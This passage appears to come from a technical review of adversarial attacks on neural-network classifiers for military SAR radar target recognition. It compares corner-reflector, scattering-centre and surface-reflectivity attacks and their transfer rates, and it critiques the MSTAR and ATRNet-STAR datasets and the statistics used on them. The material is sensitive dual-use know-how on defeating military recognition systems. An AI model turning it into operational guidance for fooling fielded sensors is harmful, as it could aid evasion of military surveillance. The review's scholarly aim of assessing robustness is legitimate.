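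| Victim | Scattering centres, original surrogate | Scattering centres, improved surrogate | PGD, original surrogate | PGD, improved surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 31% | 40% | 22.1% | 44.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 28% | 35% | 18.6% | 29.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 21% | 28% | 19.9% | 35.6% |
| VGG16 | 25% | 38% | 21.5% | 49.1% |
| Average | 26.25% | 35.25% | 20.5% | 39.7% |

With the original surrogate, the scattering centres did slightly better than PGD, even though PGD could change every pixel by 16/255. This may be because a few strong points depend less on the fine texture that differs between simulated and measured images. The improved surrogate helped PGD more than it helped the scattering centres, perhaps because Peng and colleagues designed the improvement to align gradients across the whole image.

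These differences are uncertain. With 100 images, a success rate near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and all four victim models were tested on the same images, so their results are not independent. Attacks from the improved surrogate succeeded more often against every victim, which is more convincing than the size of any single gain.

Neither study by Peng and colleagues reports how often randomly placed scattering centres would fool the victim models. Without that control, we cannot tell how much of the 25% to 35% transfer success rate depends on the surrogate and how much comes from bright points that would confuse a network wherever they appeared.

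### Reflectors and an unknown viewing angle

Lemeire and colleagues removed the assumption that the attacker knows the viewing angle. Their attacker uses trihedral corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates that meet at right angles and send a strong echo back to the radar over a wide range of directions. The attacker must choose one layout per vehicle and keep it for every view.

To predict the echoes, they modelled the reflections from each plate and passed the simulated signals through the steps a radar uses to form an image. They then added the result to measured MSTAR images. The search maximised AConvNet's average loss over images taken about every 10° around the vehicle. The attacker had full access to the network's scores and knew the radar's technical specifications.

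| Attacker's situation | Average success against AConvNet |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, unknown direction | 69.1% |
| Four reflectors in random layouts | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors, unknown direction | 40.7% |
| Eight reflectors, unknown direction | 82.2% |
| One reflector, direction known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One reflector, direction known exactly | 99.2% |

The last two rows show how much assuming a known angle helped the attacks in earlier studies. One reflector was almost always enough when the attacker could design and test it on the same image. When the radar might be up to 45° away from the expected direction, success fell by more than half.

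Random layouts are a valuable control that most physical attack studies lack. They covered all azimuths, as the optimised layouts did, so the large gap between the two shows that adding bright points was not enough on its own to fool AConvNet. Part of the gap may arise because the random reflectors could lie anywhere in the scene. Many were probably well away from the vehicle, where an extra bright point matters less. A stricter control would place the reflectors randomly but only close to the vehicle.

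The test also covered a narrower range of "unknown directions" than the term suggests. For seven of the ten vehicles, MSTAR has images at only two depression angles, 15° and 17°, so the test varied mainly the azimuth. The search used images about 10° apart in azimuth, so most of the remaining views were only a few degrees from one it had used. For the 2S1 howitzer, the success rate was 72.9% on the images used in the search and 71.0% on the rest. When the search images were 90° apart, the average success rate across all vehicles dropped to 37.0%.

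The assumed strength of the reflectors is also uncertain. MSTAR stores brightness on a relative scale, so Lemeire and colleagues could not calculate how bright a reflector of a given size should look. They set the reflector's peak brightness at half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest points. A different choice could change every success rate in the table.

Laboratory measurements support Lemeire and colleagues' model of a single reflector, but their model of the whole scene ignores echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. It also ignores the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector, which they acknowledge may make a layout appear to cover more directions than it does. They note that a real test would add surface roughness, background clutter and deviations from the planned flight path.

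### What happened when the reflectors met another network

The 69.1% is a white-box result. To test transfer, Lemeire and colleagues optimised layouts on each of five networks and tried them on the other four. AConvNet was the best surrogate, reaching 76.9% against AlexNet. Layouts optimised on the other surrogates succeeded less often against different networks. MobileNetV2 was the most resistant victim for every surrogate.

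By contrast, MobileNetV2 was much more fragile than AConvNet in the earlier noise tests. Lemeire and colleagues trained their networks with random noise, rotation, scaling and shifts, which may have made MobileNetV2 more robust. A reflector also changes the image differently from noise, so a network might resist one and not the other.

Lemeire and colleagues give the 7.4% for random layouts as a control for the attack on AConvNet but report no such figure for AlexNet. The 76.9% on AlexNet needs one too, because some of it may reflect a fragile model that any bright point near a vehicle easily confuses. As in most MSTAR transfer tests, the surrogate and victim also shared much of their training data, and the attacked images included some of it.

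### Changing the vehicle's surface

Cui and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, using RaySAR, a program that traces radar signals as they bounce between the surfaces of a 3D model. Their attack adjusts the reflectivity of thousands of small patches on the vehicle, forms a new image and measures the change in the classifier's loss. It moves the patches' reflectivity towards that of the surroundings, which makes the vehicle less distinct from the ground.

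Ten classifiers trained on simulated images all reached 100% accuracy. This is little evidence of how they would perform in difficult conditions because, as with a randomly divided MSTAR, most test images probably had a nearly identical image in the training set.

For the T-72 tank, the attack fooled the ten classifiers 70% of the time on average over 36 views. It succeeded on every view against DenseNet121, but on only 16.67% of views against Vision Transformer and 30.56% against Swin Transformer. Random changes to the surface affected only DenseNet121, whose accuracy fell by 25%.

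Cui and colleagues then tested the same altered surface from all 360 azimuths. Average success over the ten classifiers was 84.17% between 0° and 59° but only 48.00% between 120° and 179°. They suggest that the simulated camera's position made the classifiers more sensitive to changes seen from the front half of the circle. The search had used a view every 10°, so every test view was within 5° of one used in the search, and the elevation never changed. Even under these mild conditions, reporting only the best sector would have overstated the average success considerably.

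The results also varied between vehicles. The attack fooled ResNet50 on every view of the BRDM-2, 19.44% of views of the ZSU-23-4 and no views of the BTR-60. Cui and colleagues attribute the failure on the BTR-60 to its distinctive outline and texture. But the BTR-60 was among the easiest vehicles to attack with a universal pattern in *An Empirical Study*, so it is not generally hard to attack.

In separate tests of transfer between classifiers, some altered surfaces worked better on a new classifier than on the one used to design them. This might mean that the classifiers share a weakness, or that a darker vehicle is harder for all of them to recognise. Ordinary camouflage also works by reducing contrast. A useful control would be to darken the whole vehicle evenly by the same average amount and compare the error rates.

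Cui and colleagues call their results "real physics adversarial examples", in contrast to attacks that add scattering centres to a finished image. The Chinese-language survey *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述* similarly calls the earlier attacks pseudo-physical, because they consider scattering only in the image and leave out the process that forms it. RaySAR includes more of that process, but it approximates radar reflection with formulas from optics, and Lemeire and colleagues note that it needs data on material properties that are rarely available. The classifiers were trained on simulated images and the attacked images were also simulated, so the experiment cannot show that the altered surface would fool a network trained on measured images.

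### No published flight test

Lemeire and colleagues state that the literature contains no validated flight test of a complete physical attack on SAR recognition. They count *SAR-PATT* (2025), a later attack from Cui's university, among those tested only in simulation. Peng and colleagues (2022) left real-world validation to future work, and Ye and colleagues also simulated their scattering centres.

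More recent work has not clearly changed this. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports transfer between detectors of different sizes and designs, but claims only "potential for physical realization". Its attack also targets detectors, which must find objects in a larger scene, so even a successful physical trial would not directly answer the question about classifiers.

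A convincing trial would fix the attack before the flight and test it on a classifier its designers had never used. It would image the same vehicle with no reflectors, with randomly placed reflectors and with the designed layout, over several passes from different directions. Without the bare vehicle and the random layout for comparison, a wrong label could come from an unfamiliar background, an ordinary classifier error or the mere presence of extra metal.

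There also appears to be no public official statement, test report or incident that shows an adversarial perturbation misleading a fielded SAR recogniser. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because a military that fooled an opponent's system would want to keep the method secret, and an operator whose system failed would have little reason to publicise it. Even a known misidentification would be hard to attribute to an attack without the original radar data and the classifier.

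Military research bodies take the possibility of physical attacks seriously enough to fund work on them. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported *SAIPAS*, and the US Army's research laboratory supported the on-target scatterer attack. This funding does not show whether either attack would work in the field.

### Evidence from commercial vision services

The closest public evidence on deployed models comes from cloud services that classify images. In their 2016 study of transfer, Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, the Amazon classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the perturbed images and the Google classifier mislabeled 88.94%. However, the researchers knew the training data because they had supplied the handwritten digits used to train both classifiers.

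*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports a more realistic test, in which the researchers attacked major cloud companies' image recognition services without access to the models or training data. Simple surrogates did not reliably give better transfer, and no surrogate architecture was best overall. SAR experiments have likewise given conflicting results about which surrogates work well. Mao and colleagues also found that the overall $L_2$ size of a perturbation mattered more for transfer than its largest change to any pixel, and that large perturbations could transfer even when they were computed without gradients. These findings are another reason to compare SAR attacks with random changes of equal energy.

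Success against these cloud services probably overstates the threat to military radar. Researchers upload the altered photograph directly, so the perturbation does not have to pass through a sensor to reach the model. They can also see the service's answer and build their surrogates from large public collections of photographs that probably resemble the service's training data. A SAR attacker may have none of these advantages.

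On the other hand, commercial services train on far more varied images than the few thousand in MSTAR. A SAR network trained on a small collection might rely on more fragile features and be easier to fool once an attacker can produce the required echoes. Labels also complicate the comparison. An MSTAR classifier always chooses one of ten vehicles, but a photo service may return both "tank" and "vehicle" for one picture, so researchers must decide whether an attack that removes only "tank" has succeeded.

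## Audits of MSTAR and of the way attacks are tested on it

Most evidence about attacks without access to the model comes from MSTAR, because researchers have no flight tests to draw on. They have known for about twenty years that a classifier can score well on this dataset for the wrong reasons. The same weaknesses can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

### Ten vehicles on the same grass

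Each MSTAR image shows one vehicle near the centre of the frame, on flat grass with little else around it. *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) argues that this regularity lets a network score highly without learning features that would still work in other scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that MSTAR covers three grassland sites but that most of the public images come from one.

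*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists the serial numbers for a larger version of MSTAR, with three BMP2s and three T72s. This version has 14 vehicles, 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images, and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) gives the same counts. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) points out that the standard test images show the same serial numbers as the training images, so neither this version nor the usual one with ten vehicles tests a classifier on an unfamiliar vehicle.

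The test views are also close to the training views. When the depression angle changes from 17° to 15°, a bright point two metres above the ground moves along the line of sight by

$$2\,(\sin 17^\circ-\sin 15^\circ)\approx 0.07\ \text{metres},$$

or about a quarter of the radar's resolution. The shadow changes more. For a vehicle two metres high, it lengthens from about 6.5 to 7.5 metres. Speckle changes too, because seven centimetres is more than two wavelengths. But the arrangement of bright points, which identifies the vehicle, stays almost the same.

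Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf also object that developers know the test images in advance. They count more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 harder ones, so published accuracies are hard to compare.

### Recognition with the vehicle hidden

On MSTAR, classifiers can do better than guessing even when the vehicle is missing from the image, which they could not do if they relied only on the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, cite a 2005 paper by Schumacher and Schiller among the works that report this for patches of bare clutter. *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR* gives this bias as a reason for building a new dataset, made by imaging model tanks on a turntable.

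Belloni, Aouf and colleagues measured the effect in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2020). They trained an AlexNet on ordinary MSTAR images, then used published outlines to black out the vehicle, the shadow or the clutter in the test images. The table gives the accuracy over all ten classes and for four of them.

| Visible parts | All classes | BRDM2 | BTR70 | T72 | ZSU234 |
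|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% | 13% | 98% | 94% | 72% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 9% | 5% | 17% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 88% | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 3% | 6% | 16% | 99% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 37% | 70% | 0% | 4% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

The network recognised the BTR70 from clutter alone in 70% of images, but from the vehicle alone in only 6%. For the ZSU234, it relied on the vehicle instead, and did as well with the vehicle alone as with the whole image.

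The bias behind the overall accuracy of 27% with the vehicle hidden is strong in a few classes and weak or absent in others. Accuracy is 97% for the ZIL131 truck, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to this class when its confidence is low. Without ZIL131, the average falls to about 18%, and BRDM2 images account for more than half of the remaining correct classifications.

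Black masks also create images unlike any the network has seen. This unfamiliarity, rather than the loss of useful information, may cause some of the fall from 98% to 33% when the clutter is removed. Clutter can also contain information about the vehicle, because echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground may appear outside its outline.

Li and colleagues divided the credit more systematically, with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Here the players are the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter. The payoff $v(S)$ is the network's score for the true class when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible and faint noise fills the rest. With three regions, region $i$ receives

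$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(2-|S|)!}{3!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This is the average gain from revealing region $i$, over every order in which the three regions could be revealed. This example uses the accuracies from Belloni and colleagues and assumes that a fully black image always gets the same answer, and so scores about 11%. The value for clutter is then the sum of one third of its gain when revealed first (23 − 11), one sixth of its gain after the vehicle (65 − 34), one sixth of its gain after the shadow (27 − 16), and one third of its gain when revealed last (98 − 33). The total is about 33 percentage points, or 38% of the credit, compared with 47% for the vehicle and 15% for the shadow.

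Li and colleagues obtained similar shares on other networks.

| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| AConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
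| ResNet34 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Clutter counted for more than the vehicle in four of the eight networks, including the two most accurate. High accuracy on MSTAR therefore doesn't show that a network relies mainly on the vehicle. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) later reported a clutter share of 55.7% for MVGGNet in a test with changed scenes. It divided each image into only two regions and called the Shapley value a rough estimate.

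One source of the bias is brightness. The ratio of the vehicle's mean brightness to the clutter's differs between classes but is similar in each class's training and test images. Li and colleagues note that the height, density and water content of the grass all affect its echo. To test whether brightness contributes to the bias, they rescaled the clutter in each image to give a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, regardless of class. The networks then relied less on clutter, which supports the explanation. The larger networks still used it, apparently by recognising its texture, which rescaling does not change.

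### How a shared background distorts attack results

If a network uses the ground around a vehicle as a cue, the results of an attack study can be misleading in two opposite ways. Suppose a network trained on MSTAR has a margin of 1.0 for the true class, with 0.6 from the vehicle and 0.4 from the ground. A second network has learned the same vehicle features from images on varied ground, so its margin is only 0.6.

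The attacker computes the first attack on another MSTAR network and applies it to the whole image. It lowers the evidence from the vehicle by 0.3 and from the ground by 0.8. The second attack changes only the vehicle and lowers the evidence from the vehicle by 0.8.

| | Network that uses the ground | Network that ignores the ground |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Whole-image attack | −0.1 (error) | 0.3 (correct) |
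| Attack on the vehicle only | 0.2 (correct) | −0.2 (error) |

In this example, the whole-image attack transfers between MSTAR networks because they use the ground around the vehicle to identify it, and the attack would fail against a network that does not. The attack on the vehicle seems weak on MSTAR because the networks can still identify the vehicle from the ground. The example is simplified, since a network that could not use the ground would probably learn more from the vehicle, which might make it harder to fool.

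Kim and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since perturbations of the background transferred far better than those of the vehicle, although the background's larger area could also explain this. Lemeire and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Chen and others that digital attacks transfer better between SAR networks than between optical ones. Where such comparisons rest on MSTAR, the grass in the background may account for part of the difference between SAR and optical networks.

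*SRAW-Attack*, the January 2026 paper on the image-bending method, calls the second distortion "negative robustness", in which a network appears robust because it depends on the background. The attack places nine control points on a three-by-three grid and uses the network's gradients to choose how to move them. The eight outer points can move further than the central one, where the vehicle is.

In the main results, the average white-box success rate over eight networks is 78.62%, compared with 72.95% for PGD and 74.11% for the best competing method. The paper discusses surrogates and lists transferability among its keywords but reports no transfer rates, so the 78.62% is not comparable with the black-box figures from other studies.

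The comparison is also weak as a white-box test. PGD did worse than one-step FGSM on three of the eight networks, which suggests that the rival attacks were not run at full strength. In Peng and colleagues' tests, PGD fooled a ResNet-18 on nearly every image. *SRAW-Attack* gives no numerical perturbation limit that would explain the difference.

The paper's direct evidence for negative robustness is a set of heatmaps in which the networks' attention is stronger on the background than on the vehicle. Heatmaps cannot show that this attention makes a network harder to fool. A better test would measure each network's clutter share, as Li and colleagues did, and check whether networks with higher shares are harder to fool with attacks on the vehicle and easier to fool with attacks on the background.

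### What a random split leaks

The standard test separates training from test images by depression angle, but some attack studies pool the images and split them at random. *SRAW-Attack* splits them 3:1 between training and testing, and Lemeire and colleagues use 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

A random split puts neighbouring views of a vehicle in both the training and test sets. Images of one vehicle at one depression angle are one or two degrees apart in azimuth, so nearly every image has a close neighbour in each direction. If a random 75% of images go into the training set, the chance that it contains neither neighbour of a test image is $0.25^2$, or about 6%.

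| Split | Test images with an adjacent view in the training set |
|---|---|
| 17° for training, 15° for testing | None at the same depression angle, but nearly all have a close match two degrees away |
| Random, 75% for training | About 94% |
| Random, 70% for training | About 91% |

Lemeire and colleagues observe that all the images of a class show one physical scene, so neighbouring images show the same vehicle on the same patch of ground, and a network can succeed by remembering that scene. With a random split, their networks reached 98.8% to 99.7% accuracy, and those in *SRAW-Attack* reached 96.2% to 99.7%. The standard split usually gives 96% to 99%. The random split hardly raises accuracy only because the standard split is already so easy.

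In an attack study, the leak also helps the attacker, because a surrogate trained on the mixed images was trained on a near copy of the image the attacker later perturbs. The leak's effect on the victim is harder to predict, as it was for the SAMPLE victims attacked on their own training images.

MSTAR allows a stricter test for two classes. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe a common set-up in which the training set has one BMP2 and one T72, and the test set has the other two of each. At 15°, the four test vehicles provide 778 images. An attack study could train its victim models this way and report attack success separately on the vehicles not used in training, although the ground in the images would probably still be familiar from training.

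### What 1,000 images can prove

If the images in a test were independent, a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ of them would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and about twice this value gives the usual 95% margin. For the 64.6% success rate of the best universal pattern on 1,000 MSTAR images, the margin is 3 percentage points. For a rate of 35% on 100 images, about the average for scattering centres with the improved surrogate on SAMPLE, it is 9 points.

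These margins only estimate how much the rate would change with other images of the same vehicles, because they treat 100 views of one howitzer as 100 independent observations. In the universal-pattern experiment, the average success rate for a class ranged from 15.9% for the T72 to 97.1% for the 2S1, with a standard deviation of 31 points. If the ten vehicles count as ten observations, the standard error is $31/\sqrt{10}$, or 9.8 points, and the 95% margin for a sample this small is about 22 points.

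| What counts as one observation | Number | Estimate with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| An image | 1,000 | 64.6% ± 3 points |
| A vehicle | 10 | 64.6% ± 22 points |

By this calculation, the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 24 independent ones. The figure is rough because the ten vehicles were not a random sample from a larger population, and errors in one class depend on which other classes the network was trained to recognize. With one vehicle per class, the calculation also cannot separate differences between types from differences between individual vehicles.

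Even the wider margin covers only vehicles that the same radar might have imaged on the same grass, and no formula can extend it to a different sensor or site. Training adds further variation. Du and colleagues and Wan and colleagues reported results that differed by as much as 61 points for the same attack on the same pair of architectures, far more than any sampling margin could explain.

### ATRNet-STAR and the harder settings

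Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and trucks, in five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The radar used two frequency bands (X and Ku) and four combinations of transmitted and received polarisation, the direction in which the wave's electric field oscillates. Depression angles range from 15° to 60°, and the vehicles sit at random positions in the frame.

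The dataset contains 194,324 images, compared with MSTAR's 14,557, but it counts each observation eight times, once for each combination of four polarisations and two map projections. That leaves about 24,000 separate observations, which is still a large advance, mainly because they cover many more types and scenes.

Liu and colleagues trained ten classifiers in several settings. The table shows ConvNeXt, one of the strongest, and the best result of the ten.

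| Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| X band | Ku band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| One polarisation | The other three | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression of 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Azimuths from 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 33.6% |

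The networks performed fairly well on a new band or polarisation but badly on new angles and scenes. Smaller training sets cannot explain much of this, since the band test used only about 28,000 training images and accuracy was still 89.2%. HDANet, which was designed to separate the vehicle from the clutter, performed best in new scenes. This fits the view that the other networks depend on the vehicles' surroundings, although trees and buildings also hide parts of the vehicles.

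The 96% in the first row is also affected by leakage between the training and test sets. If Liu and colleagues assigned images to the two sets independently, about 97% of test images had a counterpart in the training set showing the same observation in another polarisation. An attack study that used this split would repeat one of MSTAR's main faults on a larger dataset.

For the last rows, how success is counted also matters far more than it does on MSTAR. A network that recognises 16.5% of vehicles in a new scene misclassifies the other 83.5% without any attack, so an attack's success rate there must cover only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

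Milligan directly compares the two datasets, reporting an accuracy of 0.93 on MSTAR and 0.41 on ATRNet-STAR, and attributes the drop to vehicles that are rotated or off-centre. The second figure is unreliable. Milligan describes testing the same trained network on both datasets, but the second set of results includes four classes that are missing from the first. All ten classes in the second set are MSTAR's military vehicles, whereas ATRNet-STAR's 40 types are civilian. Milligan also credits the dataset to a US Air Force report from 2020. One class has an F1 score higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible because F1 is an average of the two. The results from Liu and colleagues are much better evidence for the same general point.

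There appears to be no published transfer attack on classifiers trained on ATRNet-STAR. Newer evaluations of large SAR models do not test such attacks either. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates 116 pretrained models that researchers can adapt to radar tasks. It scores them on influence, architecture, suitability for SAR, training data, task performance and openness, but not on resistance to attack. The closest test in the benchmarks it reviews measures robustness to speckle.

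Chen and colleagues point out that few SAR datasets are public, so the images used to pretrain a model often overlap with those used to test it. An attacker and a victim could train on entirely different vehicles and still start from the same pretrained network. Their models would then probably share many features, so the transfer test would not be strict, even though the vehicles differed.

### What MSTAR is still good for

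More than half of studies on SAR target recognition still use MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues. The dataset is useful because anyone can download it, its classes are fairly balanced, and researchers can test new attacks on the same images as earlier attacks.

Two features of MSTAR matter especially for physical attacks. First, it shows each vehicle from all sides in small angular steps, whereas ATRNet-STAR has steps of 5° in the city and 30° in the other scenes. Lemeire and colleagues chose MSTAR because the other datasets they considered lack such repeated views of one scene. Second, MSTAR includes complex data, which record the phase of each echo as well as its strength. Researchers who simulate reflectors could therefore combine the simulated echoes with the recorded ones correctly, instead of just adding magnitudes.

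Milligan recommends MSTAR for developing and debugging classifiers, but not for judging how they would perform in the field, and much the same applies to attacks. Comparing two attacks on the same images and victims cancels out many of the dataset's peculiarities, so the ranking is more trustworthy than either success rate. Small differences are still doubtful. For example, CosSim-UAP beat DF-UAP by an average of 2.2 points over eight victims, but it lost on two of them, and the 95% margin on that difference is about 2.3 points. Its 12.6-point lead over GD-UAP, averaged over all surrogates, is more convincing.

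Rankings of attacks can also be misleading when the attacks change different parts of the image. If the victim models rely on the grass, attacks that alter it will rank higher on MSTAR than attacks that alter only the vehicle, even though an attacker in the field has far more control over the vehicle.

### A better test of an unseen victim

ATRNet-STAR is varied enough for researchers to test which of the attacker's advantages matter. They could train one set of victim models on X-band images of 20 vehicle types at the factory, then vary only the surrogate's training images.

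| Surrogate's training images | New difference from the victim's images |
|---|---|
| The victim's own | None |
| Factory, X band, from a different collection | Separate observations |
| Sandstone, X band | Ground and surroundings |
| Sandstone, Ku band | Radar band |
| Sandstone, Ku band, the other 20 types | Vehicle types |

Because the victims stay the same, a fall in attack success from one row to the next would come from the surrogate. The surrogates need equally large training sets, or the fall might reflect a shortage of data. All polarisations and projections of one observation must stay in the same data split. Liu and colleagues collected data at the factory several times, so the attacked images could come from a collection that neither the surrogates nor the victims were trained on.

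A universal pattern would suit every row, but an attack on individual images could be used only in the first four, because in the fifth the attacker has no images of the victim's vehicles. In the third and fourth rows, the attacker should compute the perturbation on its own image of the vehicle in the nearest pose, as in the SAMPLE experiments, not on the image under attack.

Each result should be reported with the victim's accuracy without an attack, the white-box success rate on the same victim, and the effect of a random pattern of equal energy. Further runs should confine the perturbation to the vehicle or to the background, with the same total energy. If background perturbations lost most of their effect when the surrogate's training images came from sandstone instead of the factory, the likely reason would be that the surrogate and the victim had shared a ground cue.

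The researchers should then swap the two groups of 20 vehicle types and repeat the experiment, so that they attack all 40. If attack success varied between types as much as it did on MSTAR, using 40 types would reduce the 95% margin of error from 22 points to about 10. They should calculate this margin by resampling whole vehicle types, not single images.

A team that trains both the surrogate and the victim can still tune the attack to victims it knows, even unintentionally. A second team should therefore train a final victim on unpublished measured images, including military vehicles if possible. The first team would fix every setting before handing over its perturbations, and the second team would test them once on that victim.
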